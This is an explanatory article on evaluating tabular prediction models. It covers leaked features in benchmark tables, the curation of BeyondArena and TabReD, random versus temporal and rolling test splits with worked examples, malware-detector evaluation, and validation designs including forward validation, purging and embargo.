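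Sulfur, visualizing_soil and a table of computer speed tests were already known to have forbidden inputs. Tschalzev and colleagues found three more cases. In a table of New York taxi rides, the outcome is the tip, but the inputs included the total fare, which contains the tip. The OpenML description suggested leaving the total out. For the Brazilian rentals, the outcome is the total cost, and the inputs included the rent, property tax and fire insurance that make it up. For hospital bills, the outcome is the average total payment, and the only inputs left after the benchmark's preprocessing were components of it. Rubachev and colleagues had reviewed all three tables without counting them as leaks. Including them brings the number of affected tables to at least 14 of their 100.

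Tschalzev and colleagues then compared LightGBM, XGBoost, an MLP and TabM before and after the repairs, using 15 random splits for each table. Every leak had inflated the scores of all four models, and removing it often changed their ranking. Some tables could not be repaired, such as the hospital table, which had no inputs left. In the speed tests, which measure how long a processor takes to multiply two matrices, three of the four recorded times had served as inputs for predicting the fourth. Without them, no model beat a random baseline. On the repaired visualizing_soil table, tree-based models led by so much that the researchers suspected further faults.

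Preprocessing, the changes made to a table before a model uses it, altered other comparisons. On OpenML, a higher version number means only that somebody later uploaded a table with the same name. The later table may be a heavily processed copy, and the site has no clear way to distinguish it from the original. In one version of a Seattle crime table, the outcome was a "reported time" that differed greatly from the original column, without explanation.

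The taxi dataset was still flawed after the leak was removed. An earlier user had split the start and end times of each ride into days, hours and minutes, so the models had to infer how long the ride lasted. When Tschalzev and colleagues added the duration as a feature, the ranking of tree-based models and neural networks reversed. In an electricity price dataset, they found that encoding the date as a number had favoured tree-based models, and that all the models became almost perfect when they treated the date as categorical. In a road accident dataset, adding ratios between numerical features helped tree-based models the most.

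These examples show that a model's lead can depend on a preprocessing step that a practitioner would probably have changed after a first look at the data. They do not show a consistent bias towards one type of model. They also do not show how often preprocessing changes a result, because the researchers highlighted tables where it did.

### How BeyondArena chose its tables

BeyondArena's curators tried to avoid these problems by reviewing every table by hand. They collected 1,128 candidates from 21 earlier benchmark studies, public repositories, competition websites and government sites. The candidates included tables that Erickson and colleagues had left out of TabArena because the data needed a temporal or grouped split. The curators accepted 142, or about 13%. Most of the rejected tables were duplicates, did not represent a real application or did not originally come from a prediction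 task.

To be accepted, a table needed a source that no other table in the benchmark shared, at least 100 training rows and a task that suited a random, temporal or grouped split. Its creators had to have published it for predicting a category or a number. The task also had to be a real problem for which tabular models are a competitive choice, and it could not raise obvious ethical concerns. The curators applied these rules to TabArena's own 51 tables and removed two. Every model scored perfectly on one, and the other contained diabetes data from Pima people, and the use of that data in machine learning had raised ethical objections.

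Several of these rules need human judgement. At least one of four curators reviewed each accepted table, and two or more reviewed 51% of them. The team discussed disputed cases. For the other 49%, the published decision may rest on one person's reading of the source. The curators tried to automate the work with AI agents, but the repositories rarely contained the necessary facts, and the agents made some up and misjudged others. The curators ended up making the decisions themselves, with the agents helping to write them down.

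The team recorded its work in DataFoundry, a Python framework with a standard format for dataset metadata. Each record gives the outcome column, the type of each feature, the training and test splits, any known anomalies and, if the task needs one, the time or group column. A separate notebook contains the code that turns the original file into the benchmark version. For temporal tasks, the curators also checked whether each feature would have been available at prediction time.

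Other benchmarks can reuse these records without adopting BeyondArena's rules for tuning or testing. A user who disagrees with a split can make another if the data still includes the relevant dates or identifiers. The team also keeps a backup of the processed tables, because Kaggle competitions sometimes disappear along with their data.

### Limits of the newer collections

TabReD restores the dates but only part of the collection history. Four of its eight tables come from one company, and for these Rubachev and colleagues published processed features, some of them anonymised, but not the raw logs or the code for calculating the features. A researcher can test a model on later deliveries but cannot use the original records to design better features. Rubachev and colleagues also acknowledge that the collection leans towards large industrial tables and does not cover medicine, science or social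 data. Because half the tables share a source, good results on all eight would not show that a model succeeds in eight independent businesses.

BeyondArena covers many more fields, but 103 of its 142 tables use a random split, while 21 use a temporal split and 18 a grouped one. The four company tables from TabReD make up almost a fifth of those with a temporal split. Even careful curators cannot recover dates that nobody published. Rubachev and colleagues considered a temporal split appropriate for a table of transactions by customers of the bank Santander, but impossible because the table has no dates. BeyondArena includes the same table with a random split.

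The two teams disagree about how to split some tables that do have dates. TabReD uses a temporal split for its insurance quotes, while BeyondArena uses a random one for data from the same competition. The temporal split seems better, because an insurer would presumably use such a model on new quotes, and Rubachev and colleagues saw errors on this table increase over time. Even a manually reviewed label such as "i.i.d." can therefore be disputed.

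Commercial and professional interests are another reason to check these decisions. Several of BeyondArena's creators helped to develop RealMLP, TabPFN-2.6 or TabICLv2, which all rank in its overall top five. Four of them are affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that develops tabular foundation models. They disclose these ties, and they report that such models fall behind on large and grouped tables, which is unfavourable to the company's products. Still, people who know how their own models behave may unintentionally favour certain tables or preprocessing. Outsiders can read the published reasons for each choice, but repeating all the experiments would cost about $50,000 in computing.

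## Testing on later data instead of a random sample

When a table still has its dates, an analyst can test the same models on a random sample and on later records, and a different model may perform best in each test. Suppose that a price level rises by 2 a month for ten months, while individual prices vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. One model learns the average price in each month. In a random split, the test records come from the same ten months, so the model's errors come only from the variation around those averages, and its RMSE is 1. The model has no average for month 11. If it uses the month 10 average instead, its predictions are 2 too low on average, so the expected squared error is 2² + 1² = 5 and the RMSE is about 2.24.

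Another model fits a straight line through the months. It uses the other features less well, so its RMSE is 1.2 in both tests, which is worse than the monthly model's on the random split but clearly better in month 11. The monthly model is the better choice for a task like Alice's, such as estimating missing prices within the ten months, but Bob should choose the straight line. A decision tree that uses the date as a feature has the same weakness as the monthly model, because it treats all dates after its last split alike.

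The monthly model's error also depends on how recent its training data is. If nobody retrains it, its predictions for month 12 are 4 too low on average, and its RMSE rises to 4.12. If the team first retrains it with month 11 included, the RMSE for month 12 is 2.24 again.

A similar reversal occurred in real data from AuverGrid, a network of shared computers in France. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (Shafin and Ahmed, 2026) used 347,611 computing jobs to predict how long a job would run from what was known when a user submitted it. Its performance measure was R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and worse models score below 0. In random cross-validation, a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the most similar training jobs, scored highest,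 with an R² of 0.700. When the models trained on the earliest 80% of jobs and predicted the rest, linear regression scored highest among the conventional models, with an R² of only 0.085.

That lead was fragile, since encoding user and program names differently raised gradient boosting's score to 0.107. CatBoost, which has its own way of handling such names, reached 0.239 after tuning. Even this modest score was useful. In a simplified simulation of a single server, running the jobs with the shortest predicted times first cut the average wait by 51% compared with first come, first served.

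### Why random and temporal scores differ

In the price example, the random split gives the monthly model information from the test period, because the training data includes other records from the same month as each test record. Real changes in the world can also widen the gap between the random and temporal results, for example if prices vary more in month 11 than before. A third cause, unrelated to time itself, is that the model in a temporal test is often trained on fewer records than the model in the random test it is compared with.

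Borrowed information and real change are hard to separate, because records from nearby dates help a model only if something changes between dates. If the price level had stayed flat, the monthly averages would have been no better than one overall average. To tell them apart, an analyst can train the model twice on the same number of records and test it on the same later records each time. One training set ends before the test period, and the other includes some data from within it.

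Suppose that the standard deviation of prices rises to 1.5 in month 11. A monthly model that has seen other prices from month 11 has an RMSE of 1.5, while one trained only up to month 10 has an RMSE of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. The wider variation in prices raises the RMSE from 1 to 1.5, and the lack of training records from month 11 raises it further to 2.5.

The effect of training size is easier to remove. In walk-forward testing, an analyst might cut a table into six consecutive blocks, train on the first and test on the second, then train on the first two and test on the third, and so on. Each of the five training sets contains, on average, half of the table. Five-fold random cross-validation trains on 80% every time, so its models would usually score better even if nothing changed over time.

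A size-matched random control corrects for differences in the amount of data between the random and walk-forward tests. The analyst shuffles the rows and repeats the walk-forward procedure with blocks of the same sizes, so both tests use equal numbers of training and test records and only the order differs. The remaining gap in scores still combines the effect of information that shuffling leaks from later records with the effect of real change over time.

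### TabReD's tables under both kinds of split

Rubachev and colleagues compared temporal and random splits on TabReD. They slid a window along each table to make three temporal splits, then made three random splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test records. They tested XGBoost, the retrieval-based model TabR, a plain MLP, and an MLP with numerical embeddings, which turn each number into a list of values before the network uses it. They averaged each model's results over the three splits and 15 random seeds, which set the starting point of training.

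Scores were generally worse on later data, and XGBoost's lead over the MLPs shrank on six of the eight tables (house prices, cooking times, delivery times, temperature, discount offers and insurance quotes). Rubachev and colleagues suggest that gradient-boosted trees may be better at using information from neighbouring dates, or less robust to change. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the test records differ between the two kinds of split.

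The choice of split also changed how models ranked. With random splits, TabR beat the plain MLP on cooking times and insurance quotes. On TabReD's standard temporal splits, the MLP was slightly ahead on both, with an AUC of 0.9500 against TabR's 0.9487 on insurance quotes. The features were the same in both tests, so useless or correlated features cannot fully explain TabR's weaker results on TabReD. Retrieval-based models such as TabR base each prediction on similar training records, which become a worse guide as they age.

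Temporal testing changed only part of the ranking. In a wider comparison on the standard temporal splits, an ensemble of MLPs with embeddings had the best average rank, 2.4, and XGBoost was second at 2.9. LightGBM had an average rank of 3.1, CatBoost 3.4, the single MLP with embeddings 3.8, the plain MLP 5.0, ModernNCA 5.6 and TabR 6.0. A practitioner who picked XGBoost using a random split would still have had a good model for most of these tables. The main exception was the table of discount offers, where the plain MLP had an AUC of 0.6015 and XGBoost 0.5763.

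Scores also varied more on later data, most visibly for house prices, delivery times and discount offers. The 15 seeds show how much the outcome depends on chance in training, but each table had only three test periods, which is too few to estimate well how much the outcome depends on the period.

### A small and uneven gap on OpenML tables

Eight tables, half of them from one company, are too few to establish how large the gap usually is. To find more, Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, searched 1,853 OpenML tables for columns whose names suggested time, and found such columns in 129 tables. In 23 of these, the column held something unrelated to the order of the records, such as weekly hours worked or the length of a hospital stay. Another 92 tables contained currency exchange rates, and the remaining 14 had real timestamps. On each table, Roth compared the AUC from walk-forward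 testing with that from a size-matched random control.

| Tables | Number | Mean AUC gap (random minus temporal) |
|---|---|---|
| Real timestamps, no currencies | 14 | +0.023 |
| Currency exchange rates | 92 | −0.006 |
| Misleading time columns | 23 | +0.002 |

The gap averages 0.023 but varies widely between tables. Random testing gave the higher score on eight of the 14. If each method were equally likely to score higher on any given table, random testing would still do so on eight or more about 40% of the time. Roth attributes the average to a few fields where the data drift over time, including electricity markets (+0.03), a drug directory (+0.03) and road safety (+0.02).

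The largest gap, 0.12, came from a sample of 20,000 card payments in a fraud table. On the full table of about 284,000 payments, the gap was 0.013 after the correction for training size. Fraud is rare, so the sample contains few cases of it, which makes the AUC unstable. If the overall average includes the 0.12, this one table accounts for more than a third of it, and using 0.013 instead would lower the average to about 0.015.

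Roth used the currency tables as a check, reasoning that past prices in an efficient market give a model nothing to exploit. The near-zero gap suggests that the procedure doesn't create a gap where none exists. But the check is a weak test of whether the procedure can detect a real gap, because a model with nothing to learn should have an AUC near 0.5 with any split.

These results justify treating the gap as specific to each application. An analyst cannot subtract 0.023 from the score on a random split to get the score on later data, and for many tables this correction would change the score in the wrong direction. Roth also warns that the gap could be larger than the average. The 14 tables are public benchmarks, and a company's own system may use features calculated over past periods, which create more ways for later information to enter training.

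### Misleading ratios in financial news

Markets are hard to predict from past prices, but a random split can make them look predictable from the news. In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026) used 49,799 articles to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the next trading day. For the temporal split, they trained models on articles from before April 2025 and tested them on articles from June 2025 onwards. For each combination of features and model, they compared the result with the average over ten random splits of the same size.

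They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The features came from weighted word counts or from MiniLM and FinBERT, two language models that turn text into lists of numbers. The table shows some of the results.

| Features and model | Random MCC | Later MCC | Difference | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
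| Words in title, gradient boosting | 0.026 | 0.029 | −0.003 | 0.9 |
| FinBERT, logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.008 | 1.1 |
| FinBERT, random forest | 0.154 | 0.051 | 0.103 | 3.0 |
| MiniLM, random forest | 0.178 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 5.4 |
| Words and other data, gradient boosting | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.064 | 6.5 |

The random test favoured flexible models. Of the 13 combinations, MiniLM with a random forest ranked first on random splits but fourth on later articles, while FinBERT with logistic regression rose from sixth to first. A random split can leak information about the test outcomes into training. For example, two articles about the same company on the same day share an outcome, and one can land in training and the other in the test. Flexible models are better at memorising such details.

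The ratios are much less reliable than the ranking. Xue and colleagues warn that a ratio becomes unstable when the score on later data is close to zero. On another news dataset, a random forest scored 28.9 times higher on a random split than on later articles, but only because its MCC on the later articles was 0.001. That temporal split also spanned the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so real change in the markets probably contributed to the low score.

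The ratio of 6.5 in the table has the same problem. With 17,279 independent test articles, chance typically moves an MCC near zero by about 0.008. If the later score had been 0.020 instead of 0.012, the ratio would have been 3.8, and at 0.004 it would have been 19. The difference between the scores would have changed only from 0.064 to 0.056 or 0.072. Measured by this difference, MiniLM with a random forest lost more than twice as much as the model with the highest ratio.

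The audit also shows that unequal training and test sizes can inflate the gap between scores on random splits and scores on later data. When the researchers trained the whole FinBERT network on the headlines, its MCC was 0.174 on random splits and 0.064 on later data, a ratio of 2.7. After they matched the sizes, the ratio fell to 1.75 and the difference fell from 0.110 to 0.048, so more than half of the original gap came from the unequal sizes. The remaining gap was unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap.

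### Which model families do well on later data

TabReD and the financial-news audit each test their own data under two splits. BeyondArena uses only one kind of split for each table, so its results show which models do well on tables that need temporal testing, but not how a random split would change them.

For each of the benchmark's 21 temporal tables, the curators chose how far ahead the application would need to predict. They then moved the cut-off date back several times, training on everything before each date and testing on the period after it. They dropped any cut-off that left less than half of the original data for training, because such a small set would no longer represent the application.

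Foundation models led on the 103 tables with random splits, where TabICLv2 had the best average rank. A tuned ensemble of RealMLP models led on the temporal tables. RealMLP also led on the grouped tables, but the ranking there was much less certain. The first version of *Beyond IID* concluded that foundation models fail to compete with traditional models on temporal data.

The conclusion in the current version is weaker, because temporal tables also tend to be large. Of the 21 temporal tables, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the other tables. To separate the effect of the temporal split from that of size, the researchers recorded how the best foundation model on each table ranked among 28 entries. They then fitted a linear regression to predict this rank from the type of split, the number of rows and columns, and the kinds of feature.

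Before adjustment for other dataset properties, the best foundation model ranked 3.8 places worse on datasets with a temporal split. After the regression accounted for those properties, the difference was 0.18 places (p = 0.91). Only two properties remained significant. The model ranked about 8 places worse on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and about 6 places worse on datasets with a grouped split.

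Part of the original gap arose because some models could not run on large tables. The researchers did not run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, which made up more than half of the temporal tables, and gave them the scores of a default random forest instead. This substitution does not fully explain the effect of size, because TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 did run on the large tables and still fell far behind.

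The regression does not rule out a moderate disadvantage for foundation models on temporal tables. Only about nine of these tables have 100,000 rows or fewer, and the 95% confidence interval for the temporal effect runs from 2.8 places better to 3.1 places worse. The results give a company with 20,000 dated records no good reason to reject a foundation model, but the company should test it on its own later data.

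Foundation models can also learn to account for change. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trained a version of TabPFN on millions of artificial tables in which the relations between variables shifted over time. The model receives the date of each record, so it can estimate how a relation has been changing and extend the trend, as the straight line did with the price level. On 18 small datasets, its average AUC on later data was 0.832, against 0.786 for the best alternative.

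Eight of those datasets were artificial problems, which may suit a model trained on artificial drift. Still, the result stands out from earlier attempts. Helli and colleagues note that in Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark of five datasets that change over time, none of 13 methods consistently beat ordinary training, although many were designed to handle shifts.

### Testing on a series of later dates

With rolling test dates, the analyst repeats a temporal test at several cut-off dates. Bob could train on payments from January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August. If his company retrains monthly, the gap between training and test data is about the same as the gap between training and live data. He can let the training period grow each time or keep its length fixed by dropping the oldest month. Dropping old months helps if old fraud patterns have become misleading.

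The choice of test split can greatly change a model's score, as a simple baseline in the AuverGrid study shows. The baseline predicts a job's running time from a moving average of the same user's earlier jobs, with more weight on recent ones. Shafin and Ahmed made sure that it never used later jobs, even in the random split. Its R² still fell from 0.638 in the random split to −0.157 on the latest 20% of jobs.

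In the random split, the average could include jobs that the user had submitted shortly before. In the temporal split, it included no jobs after the cut-off date, so it became more outdated with every test job. A live system would keep updating the average, so the temporal split's score of −0.157 is probably too low. The random split's 0.638 is probably too high, because an earlier job may still have been running when the next one arrived. Moving the test date forward in steps and updating the average frequently would give a more realistic estimate than either split.

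Malware researchers have developed this kind of testing further than most, because attackers keep changing their programs. Published malware detectors for Android phones had F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious apps caught, and 1 is perfect. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that such scores were often too high because some detectors were trained on apps newer than the ones they were tested on, and some tests contained an unrealistic proportion of malware.

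Malware often comes in families of closely related programs. If a random split puts one member of a new family in the training data, the detector can recognise its relatives in the test, although in reality the whole family would have been unknown. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. About 10% were malicious, roughly in line with estimates for Android at the time. The study trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on later ones, month by month. Performance could be as much as 50% lower once both faults were removed. That drop reflects the more realistic proportion of malware as well as the effect of time.

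A monthly test produces a curve, which is harder to compare across detectors than a single score. The TESSERACT framework summarises it as the area under time (AUT). If s_1, …, s_N are the scores in N consecutive test periods, then

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (s_k + s_{k+1})/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results, so a detector with perfect scores in every period has an AUT of 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55)/3 = 0.70, the same AUT as a detector that scores 0.70 every month. The curve is still needed to choose between them, because a company that retrains monthly would prefer the detector that starts at 0.9, while one that rarely retrains would prefer the steady detector. The AUT also depends on the number of periods, so a fading detector has a higher AUT over four months than over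 forty.

The choice of score can also hide change over time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) applied the TESSERACT protocol to 14 months of Windows malware.

The researchers trained LightGBM on the first three months of data and tested it on each later month. They set an alarm threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in two of the later months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%, even though the model's AUC never fell below 0.9986. At the 0.62% rate, a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get 6,200 false alarms a day instead of the intended 1,000.

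AUC did not reveal this because it depends only on how a model ranks the files, and the ranking can stay almost perfect while all the scores drift upwards. Malware from families absent from the training data also grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports that overall detection in the last two months was 99.5% with monthly retraining and 96.2% without it.

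Testing on later data is still uncommon in some branches of security. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies, mostly reviews, of datasets for detecting attacks on industrial control systems. None of the studies reported streaming evaluation, in which a model handles records in the order they arrive.

### One future period is a single noisy draw

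A random split draws test records from the whole history of a table, while a temporal split may draw them all from a single month, such as a December or a month during a pandemic. Critics of temporal testing can fairly object that the result may depend more on that month than on the model. Adding test records from the same month does not help much, because they share its peculiarities.

Suppose that a model's AUC varies between months with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that a random split overstates its long-run average on future months by 0.023, the mean gap that Roth found. If each test has plenty of records, the random-split score is off from that average by about 0.023 and a score from one later month is typically off by 0.03, so the random split is slightly more accurate. Averaging the scores from two independent later months reduces the typical error to 0.03/√2 = 0.021, and averaging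 four reduces it to 0.015. The objection is therefore a good argument against relying on one later period, but a weak one against temporal testing in general.

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) makes a similar case for malware detectors. It warns of "lucky" temporal splits, in which the chosen dates happen to suit a detector. It recommends rolling windows so that results don't depend on a single split, which is also why analysts use several folds in cross-validation. It also proposes a modified measure, A-AUT, to reduce the influence of a lucky split.

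Comparing models is often easier than estimating how well one will perform. If a holiday season lowers every model's AUC by 0.03, the difference between two models tested on the same months stays the same. When a random split leaks information from the test set into training, the effect doesn't cancel out this way, because the leak helps some models more than others.

The further back the test date is moved, the less data remains for training, and the less the test period may resemble the period in which the model will be used. Neighbouring months also tend to be alike, so twelve monthly tests provide less information than twelve independent ones. The analyst can still report the result for each period, which shows whether a model regularly outperforms the others or has a better average only because of one unusual month.

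Even a statistically strong result from one period may not carry over to another. In the financial-news audit, only articles about mergers and acquisitions seemed to predict share prices on later data, with an MCC of 0.138 on 786 test articles. When Xue and colleagues shuffled the outcomes 10,000 times, fewer than 1 in 1,000 shuffles produced a score this high. Because articles from the same week may be related, they also resampled whole weeks and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 0.066 to 0.205.

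Both calculations describe uncertainty within the test period. When the researchers added the two months of validation articles to the training data, the score fell to 0.068. When they trained and tested the same kind of model on merger news from an older US collection, covering 2009 to 2020, its MCC was −0.011. The two collections also differ in markets and sources, so time may not be the only reason for the lower score.

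## Choosing a model when the test period lies in the future

Bob has to choose a model before he can test it on later payments. He must use only older payments to pick its settings and, for a neural network, to decide when to stop training. He uses an inner split of these payments both to look for a model that will do well in the test period and to predict that model's score.

A validation split can rank models correctly but estimate their performance badly, or the reverse. Suppose two models would have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78 on next month's payments. One validation set gives them AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88, which are far too high but in the right order. Another gives them 0.79 and 0.80, which are close to the true values but rank the worse model first.

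The inner split also affects the model, because the model is not trained on the validation records unless the analyst adds them back and retrains. In the earlier example of steadily rising prices, if month 10 were held back for validation, the monthly model would predict month 11 from the average for month 9, and its RMSE would rise from 2.24 to 4.12.

### Random inner splits on TabReD

TabReD's standard protocol trains on the oldest data, validates on newer data and tests on the newest. Cai and Ye kept the test sets and changed only how they split the remaining data into training and validation sets. They tuned 11 models, most with 100 trials, and trained each model's best configuration with 15 random seeds.

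Random inner splits gave better models than TabReD's temporal ones, even though the test period still lay in the future. Scores improved by an average of 2.17% across models and datasets, where an improvement means a higher AUC or a lower RMSE. Cai and Ye's new temporal split did about as well, improving scores by 2.18%. The table shows their test results for XGBoost.

| Task | Measure | TabReD's split | Random split | Cai and Ye's split |
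|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount offers | AUC | 0.5764 | 0.6200 | 0.6199 |
| Insurance quotes | AUC | 0.9609 | 0.9625 | 0.9625 |
| Loan defaults | AUC | 0.8627 | 0.8452 | 0.8644 |
| House prices | RMSE | 0.2475 | 0.2298 | 0.2262 |
| Cooking times | RMSE | 0.4823 | 0.4806 | 0.4792 |
| Delivery times | RMSE | 0.5459 | 0.5468 | 0.5520 |
| Car journeys | RMSE | 0.1616 | 0.1611 | 0.1610 |
| Temperature | RMSE | 1.4699 | 1.4566 | 1.4700 |

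Nearly all of XGBoost's improvement came from two tables, discount offers and house prices. On the other six, the average change was less than 0.1% with either split, and the random split made the loan default model clearly worse. Other models followed a similar pattern. On those six tables, random splits improved CatBoost and ModernNCA by about 0.3% and made TabM about 0.1% worse. The overall average improvement of about 2% is therefore a poor guide to what to expect on a new table.

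The inner split also explains part of the plain MLP's earlier lead over XGBoost on discount offers. In Cai and Ye's version of the experiment, the MLP led by 0.010 with TabReD's split (0.5866 against 0.5764) but by only 0.002 with their own split.

These results concern the choice of settings within one family of models. Cai and Ye did not use validation scores to choose between families, where a random inner split can lead to a bad choice. In the price example, it would lead us to choose the monthly model, although the straight line is much better in month 11. The inner split is also used to estimate test scores, but Cai and Ye did not examine how closely the validation scores predicted them.

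### Training lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye give two explanations for the weakness of TabReD's temporal split. The first is training lag, which arises because the newest records go into the validation set and the model never learns from them. The second, which they call validation bias, is that the validation period is closer to the training data than the test period is. Choosing settings by validation score therefore favors those that work a short time ahead, even though the model will be tested further ahead.

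To separate these effects, they compared four designs, (a) to (d), using ModernNCA, TabM and an MLP with numerical embeddings. A simplified version of the layout divides the past into four equal blocks, from block 1 (the oldest) to block 4, with the test period after block 4.

| Design | Training blocks | Validation block |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| (b) | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| (c) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
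| (d) | 2 and 3 | 1 |

Designs (a) and (b) have the same validation and test sets, but (b) trains on newer records. Moving from (a) to (b) improved test scores by 1.62% on average. ModernNCA improved most, by 2.19%, as expected of a retrieval-based model.

Designs (a) and (c) have the same training and test sets. In (c), validation comes immediately after training, although the test is much later. Design (a) leaves a gap before validation, which makes validation more like the test. Moving from (c) to (a) improved the scores by 0.59%. Because the training records were identical, the gain must have come from better settings or a better stopping point.

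Designs (b) and (d) differ in whether the validation block comes after or before the training blocks. Validating on older data made the scores 0.91% worse, which was less than the 1.62% gained from training on newer records. Cai and Ye concluded that validating on older data is worthwhile if it frees the newest data for training. Their proposed split therefore validates on the oldest records and trains on all the later ones.

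Validating backwards makes sense if the data change by a similar amount over a given interval in either direction. Cai and Ye measured how much the distribution of records differed between dates and found that pairs of dates the same distance apart usually differed by similar amounts. This assumption held least well for house prices and discount offers, whose records are spread so unevenly over time that sets of equal size cover periods of very different lengths.

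The evidence for training lag also comes mostly from two tables, house prices and discount offers, which account for almost all of the 1.62% average improvement. On the other six tables, training on newer records improved each model by an average of 0.05% or less, and it made all three models slightly worse at predicting temperature. Temperature follows a yearly cycle, so the most recent months may not be the best guide to the next ones.

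Cai and Ye also encoded each date as a set of daily, weekly, monthly and yearly waves, with an optional trend, which improved the three models they compared by 0.54% on average. Entering the date as a single number made the models slightly worse. A later paper, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), argues that methods for adapting models over time and the choice of validation split have largely separate effects. It also notes that temporal tabular data still has no standard training protocol.

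### The instability of random splits

An analyst who uses only one random inner split may get an unlucky one. Averaged over the 11 models, the standard deviation of the test scores was 154% higher with random splits than with TabReD's split, but only 17% higher with Cai and Ye's split than with TabReD's.

The comparison is not quite fair to random splits. The standard deviation for random splits covers 45 results, from three splits with 15 seeds each, while the temporal figures cover 15 seeds on one fixed split. Results on temporal splits would have varied more if the researchers had moved the cut-off dates. A few models with tiny standard deviations also account for much of the 154% average increase. The increase was 616% for LightGBM and 456% for XGBoost, but only 2% for the plain MLP, and the median was 75%.

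Still, the instability was sometimes large enough to matter. On loan defaults, XGBoost's standard deviation rose from 0.0005 to 0.0091 with random splits, and its mean AUC fell by 0.0175. Averaging several models trained on different random splits would reduce this risk but would take more computing.

### Time-blocked folds in BeyondArena

BeyondArena's evidence seems to favour the opposite choice. For tables with a temporal test, the benchmark uses blocked cross-validation within the training data, sorting the records by time and using eight consecutive blocks as the folds. For most models, the final prediction is the average across the eight fitted versions. This split does not affect tabular foundation models, which the benchmark does not tune.

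*Beyond IID* tested the effect of these folds by replacing them with random ones. The original folds led to a better average rank in every comparison. A linear model and LightGBM clearly benefited from them, while extra trees, a relative of the random forest, hardly changed. The models ranked in the same order with either kind of fold (Kendall's tau of 1.00).

This small experiment used only those three models and the first outer split of each table. It also pooled the temporal tables with the grouped ones, so some of the benefit may have come from keeping groups together. The tau of 1.00 is weak evidence that the inner split does not affect rankings, because three models can be ordered in only six ways. When the comparison included untuned models, one result changed with the inner split. A tuned ensemble of extra trees beat an untuned LightGBM only with random inner folds.

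The results do not contradict Cai and Ye's, because blocked cross-validation does not create the training lag of TabReD's split. Seven of the eight models train on the whole newest block. With random folds, each of the eight trains on about seven eighths of it, so the final average draws on about as much recent data in both cases. The two methods differ mainly in validation, since blocked folds test each model on a period it has not seen, while random folds test it on records scattered among the training dates.

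TabReD's split validates on a new period, which should help, but keeps the newest data out of training, which can hurt more. Cai and Ye's proposed split keeps that data in training and closely resembles the fold of blocked cross-validation that holds out the oldest block. Together, the two studies suggest training on the newest data while validating on whole periods that the model has not seen, but *Beyond IID* calls the best validation method for temporal data an open question.

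### Forward validation

Blocked cross-validation often trains on records from both before and after the validation block, so the model has to fill in a missing period rather than predict a future one. Forward validation avoids this by moving through the data in order, as in the rolling tests of the previous section, but entirely within the data before the final test:

1. Choose a cut-off date and how far ahead the model will have to predict.
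2. Train every candidate on records from before the cut-off whose outcomes were known by then.
3. Score the candidates on the period after the cut-off.
4. Move the cut-off forward and repeat, then choose the candidate with the best average score.
5. Retrain this candidate on all the data available before the final test.

The last step in the list removes the lag that worsened model performance on TabReD. However, the analyst can no longer use validation scores to decide when to stop training a neural network, because the validation records are now in the training set. One solution is to train for the number of rounds that worked best in the earlier steps. The new data may need a different number, so retraining carries some risk too.

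Forward validation is well suited to predicting a model's score in live use, because it tests each model on records later than those it was trained on. However, the early models train on little data. If the first cut-off comes after a fifth of the records, the settings that work best there may produce a model too simple for the full dataset. An analyst can therefore choose the settings with blocked folds and then estimate the score on several later periods.

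### Purging and embargo

Keeping whole periods together is not enough when outcomes extend into later periods. Suppose a model predicts each day how much a share's price will change over the next 20 days. The outcome for 31 May covers 1 to 20 June, and the outcome for 1 June covers 2 to 21 June, so they share 19 of their 20 days. If daily changes are independent and equally variable, their correlation is 19/20, or 0.95.

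If an analyst assigns 80% of days to training at random, a validation day has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data (1 − 0.2²). Neighbouring days usually have similar features and outcomes. A flexible model can therefore match a validation day to its neighbour and repeat the neighbour's outcome, which gives it an excellent validation score without being able to predict future prices.

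Purging removes the training records whose outcome windows overlap those of the validation records. Suppose the validation period is June, and its earliest outcome window begins on 2 June and its latest ends on 20 July. The record from 13 May is the first whose window reaches 2 June, so the analyst removes the records from 13 to 31 May. If training also uses later data, the analyst also removes the records from 1 to 19 July, because the record from 19 July is the last whose window begins by 20 July.

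Purging the days before the validation period also matches live use, where the most recent outcomes are still incomplete. When a model makes its prediction at the end of 1 June, the newest complete outcome is the one for 12 May. Training on records up to 31 May would therefore use outcomes that were not yet known.

An embargo excludes further records from training after the validation period, because records can be related even when their outcome windows do not overlap. With a ten-day embargo, the training data would resume on 30 July instead of 20 July. If the features summarise the past 60 days, the records from late July still contain prices from the period that the June outcomes cover. To remove this overlap entirely, the training data could not resume until 18 September.

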